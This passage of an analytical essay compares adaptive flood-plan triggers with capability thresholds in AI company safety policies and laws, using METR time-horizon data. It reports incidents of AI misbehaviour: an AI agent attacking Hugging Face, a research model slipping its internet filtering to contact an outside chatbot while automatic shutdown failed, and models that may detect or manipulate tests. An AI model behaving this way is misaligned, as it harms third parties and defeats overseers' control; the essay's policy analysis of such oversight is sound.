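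Matching matters because the places that adopt these plans are unusual. According to the 2024 review, the most comprehensive applications are in places with resources and programmes that last for years. Without matching, a researcher could easily mistake the effects of wealth and good organisation for effects of the pathways.

There are also too few mature plans to judge the results. Suppose half of all fixed plans deliver their works on time and using pathways would raise this to 70%, a large improvement. Researchers would need about 93 places in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Valente and Pinho name three prominent examples worldwide.

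None of these reviews makes such a comparison. All 40 cases that Malekpour and Newig studied used adaptive planning, so there were no fixed plans to compare them with. The 61 coastal places vary in how far they use pathways, but they aren't matched, and experts scored both the pathways and the evidence of lower risk in the same exercise.

*Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways* (2024), a modelling study of New York City, presents a method for choosing the best sequence and timing of investments. It argues that pathways have so far rarely been based on thorough quantitative analysis, so the choice between them can be strongly subjective. The method is a useful improvement in planning, but it can't show whether a council would invest in the year calculated to be best.

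A smaller comparison might be possible now in New Zealand, where councils have all had the same national guidance since 2017 but have adopted it to different degrees. Researchers could compare stretches of coast instead of whole plans, and look at results that should appear early, such as whether a council has reserved land, published its measurements or put money in its budget. This would test whether pathways help councils prepare, but not whether they reduce floods.

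The effect on floods will be harder to establish. Researchers can measure greenhouse gas emissions precisely but have difficulty identifying what adaptation has taken place, according to the Tyndall Centre's *Identifying and evaluating climate change adaptation action* (2025). Magnan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 1,600 publications on adaptation. Only about 3% of them contained evidence that the measures had reduced risk.

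More years of practice may not be enough to judge these plans without a comparison group. *Adaptive management* reviews an older, related approach to managing natural resources. Some of the researchers it cites considered the approach well established, while others found few practical successes and high rates of failure.

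## What does this record suggest for AI policy tied to indicators?

The lesson from flood and coastal plans that applies best to AI is to prepare the response before the trigger is reached. AI developers need this even more than flood authorities do, because the capabilities they monitor can grow many times over while they work out what to do. In August 2026, OpenAI had evidence that a model might have reached a danger level named in its own rules while it was still defining some of the safeguards. AI also differs from rising seas in other ways, some of which make the risk easier to manage. For example, a developer can stop training a model, an option with no equivalent for a council facing rising seas.

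### Thresholds in company policies and laws

In AI policy tied to indicators, a developer or legislature chooses what to measure and states what must happen when it reaches a given level. One form is the if-then commitment, which *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes as a rule that if a model has a certain capability, development or deployment must halt until certain safeguards are in place.

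Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The examples below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The description of California's law, in effect since January 2026, is from TensorFeed.

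| Whose rule | Indicator | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | What a model can do | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls and security against theft |
| Anthropic | Pace of AI progress | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research | Far stronger security, logs of all critical development work, outside review |
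| California | Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | Alert from a monitoring system | Staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Pause the activity |

Companies call such levels "capability thresholds". In flood-plan terms, they are meant to be triggers, because reaching one should start a response. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the models that the Californian and European laws cover.

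A few writers on AI policy have drawn on adaptive planning. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends dynamic adaptive policy pathways alongside computer models that generate thousands of scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) both cite the wider literature on planning under deep uncertainty, and the second also cites work on flood risk.

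*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers should draw on adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. It compares prominent AI frameworks and finds that they allow for revision but don't specify what information would prompt it. The US standards agency NIST, for example, calls its risk framework a "living document" and commits to reviewing it regularly. This is much like the Dutch programme, which has regular reviews but no triggers in its pathway maps.

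### Five doublings in 18 months

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

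If a government needs 18 months to agree on a rule, hire specialists and set up a testing laboratory, the task length doubles five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. At the 3.6 mm a year measured at Southend, the sea rises about 5 mm in 18 months and about 5 cm in 15 years.

Because the growth is exponential, a planner has to divide where the flood formula subtracts:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

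Suppose the government wants its response working by the time AI can complete a month of skilled work (about 160 hours). Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach that level in a little over nine months.

| Lead time | Trigger | When the decision is due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | in about 6 months |
| 6 months | 50 hours | in about 3 months |
| 12 months | 16 hours | about 3 months ago |
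| 18 months | 5 hours | about 9 months ago |

Underestimating the lead time by six months makes this trigger more than three times as high as it should be. The same mistake in the invented town, where the sea rises 6 mm a year, would make its trigger 3 mm too high.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change matters over 18 months, because the growth factor could then be anything from 23 to 47 instead of 32. The task lengths are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, that would move a trigger by about four months, which is small compared with the 20 years a coastal planner might wait for a clear signal from a tide gauge.

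It's much less clear what the number means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 32 doesn't correspond to any fixed increase in ability, let alone in danger.

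*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's growth rate, a 33-fold increase takes about 18 months, so two reasonable measures of how long a task AI can do could reach the same policy trigger a year and a half apart. The gap may be wider, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure has also grown more slowly than the benchmarks predict.

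AI indicators have nearly the opposite problem from coastal ones. Tide gauges measure the right thing but take decades to show a change in the trend. AI benchmarks show change within months, but nobody is sure how well they represent the danger. Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Who measures, and who decides what to publish

Measuring the sea level doesn't change it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy, because that reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to the model's goals, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

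Developers also have an interest in the result because a high score could delay a product or commit them to expensive security. Dutch researchers worried that officials would game indicators that had real consequences, and an AI developer has a stronger motive to do so than most officials. That makes a named body with its own budget and a fixed review date more important for AI than for floods.

The nearest AI example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is only a partial fit. It is an outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers, which may well be true, and METR was allowed to disclose how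 much was missing. But readers still have to take a good deal on trust, whereas no riverside landowner could withhold readings from the gauge at Southend.

Review dates also have to be closer together. At METR's rate, the six years between Dutch reviews would contain 20 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. That is fast enough, but a fixed date is also meant to make people look at the evidence when they would prefer not to. The risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 are better suited to that than policy revisions are, especially as the company aims to have independent experts review them.

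### Safeguards that were not ready

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is an example of a developer having a trigger but only part of the response. OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August, the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. A few weeks earlier, in a separate incident, one of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

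On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In the weeks since the attack, it had defined stronger security requirements and started to put them in place. Many Astra workloads remained paused because they didn't yet meet those requirements.

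OpenAI responded better than Byron Shire, where the erosion probably reached the trigger and no house was moved. But OpenAI was designing part of its defence after it had a model that might get through the old defence. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

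Preparation also needs a budget. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A company that hasn't set this capacity aside will have to take it from research or paying customers just when both need more computing. Hawke's Bay had a similar dispute about funding groynes, though the sums were much smaller.

A planned response can also fail when it is needed. On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that kept it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The measuring and reporting had worked, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until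 someone stopped it by hand. Regular drills would probably have exposed the fault earlier. By November a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Triggers that leave too little time

Anthropic's rule about the pace of research is the most interesting test of whether AI triggers allow for lead time. One way to meet the rule is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have. Anthropic compares the new rate both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the change.

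Anthropic chose this level because the other dangers in its policy could develop very quickly once it is reached. But its planned measures include research projects on "unprecedented levels of security", which are unlikely to be quick. The level therefore looks more like an adaptation threshold, the point where present safeguards stop being good enough, than a trigger set some distance before that point. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, tied to less demanding measures, may be sensible. Flood planners would call these thresholds signals and would want them in the plan from the start.

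Progress may already have reached Anthropic's level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The central estimate matches Anthropic's level, but the range extends well above and below it. The comparison periods may also differ, because AI could already have been speeding up research before October 2025.

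More data would narrow the range, but if the pace of progress has doubled, a year of waiting would allow two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested for the Netherlands that weak evidence should be enough to start preparing, and that only expensive and irreversible steps should require strong evidence. The same rule would work well for AI policy. The present estimate is surely strong enough to justify starting the security projects, whatever Anthropic concludes about the threshold.

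Limits on computation leave more time because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it. A legislature can therefore require safety work before the model exists. But these limits go out of date as algorithms improve. In an example in its policy, Anthropic supposes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a ninth as many, and California's limit would no longer cover the new model. The limit needs regular recalculation, like the invented town's 0.28 m.

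OpenAI has proposed that developers share a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), one of the measures would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is probably easy to compare between companies, but it is only distantly related to any particular harm. The proposal also doesn't specify the level, so it hasn't yet moved beyond the first of the six steps.

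### Incidents and forecasts

In London and the Netherlands, forecasts changed the plans more than measured triggers did, and in New York a storm was the main reason for change. AI looks similar so far. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of the incident with the chatbot, without waiting for a capability score to reach a set level.

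OpenAI cites both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as causes of the August slowdown. It restricted its research systems immediately after the attack, before it made its finding about Astra. That finding then led it to monitor all use of Astra with tools, as well as training and evaluation. Adding this monitoring was closer to acting on a measured trigger than anything in the Thames plan, even though the evidence was preliminary.

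A forecast can also lead a developer to loosen a rule. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In 2026 it separated the measures it would take by itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to follow alone. Its reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

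GovAI thinks it's better for a company to admit such limits than to keep commitments it won't follow. Byron Shire's unenforced retreat conditions support this view. But people tend to revise a rule just when it becomes burdensome, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are being honest about its limits or just avoiding the burden.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had written their triggers several years ago. Its hypothetical list from 2020 includes models behaving in ways that look deceptive. The paper argues that AI has met or nearly met every condition on the list, and concludes that companies should pause. Anyone writing such a list today can choose conditions they know have come true, so the list doesn't show that a company broke a promise. It is still a useful check on whether people have got used to something that would once have alarmed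 them, as New Zealand residents get used to a road that floods more every year.

### Objections to the comparison

The best objection is that AI developers control the hazard. The invented town has to finish its wall while the water rises, but a developer that isn't ready can stop training and catch up. If every leading developer did this, lead time would matter far less, because the indicator would stop moving while they worked. One company's pause doesn't stop it. The day after OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work or releases but neither was stopping. A government that can't halt training is in much the same position as the town.

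AI measures are also easier to reverse than flood barriers. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and at METR's rate the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 9% in a fortnight. A false alarm that delays work by a fortnight is far less serious than a barrier built 13 years early, so developers can set their triggers low and accept more false alarms. Flood planners' caution about acting on noisy evidence shouldn't carry over to short pauses. But a company can't recall a model once it has published the files needed to run it, or once somebody has stolen them, so the security and testing required before that point need their full lead time.

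Feedback is also quicker in AI. OpenAI learned within hours that its shutdown had failed and had a new system within two months, whereas the Environment Agency went nearly a decade without measuring waves on the Thames. A developer can therefore rely less on a detailed long-term pathway and more on trying things and correcting them, but only if the early failures are small and visible. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give quick but misleading feedback.

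Finally, twelve companies with safety frameworks should find it easier to agree than the many owners of London's river walls. But unlike the wall owners, the companies compete and could lose customers by acting first. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and OpenAI wants shared thresholds for a similar reason. Having fewer actors makes such an agreement possible, but it would still need independent monitoring to check that they all keep to it, as flood plans did.

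Preparing the response is worthwhile even if all these objections are right. A developer that pauses needs to know what work to do during the pause and what evidence would justify ending it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

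Governments can prepare in a similar way for incidents, which seem to prompt action more reliably than benchmarks do. New York had a long rebuilding plan within eight months of Sandy, but had to write much of it after the flood. AI incidents are frequent enough that a legislature with a drafted rule, a costed inspection team and a list of required evidence probably wouldn't have to wait long to use them.
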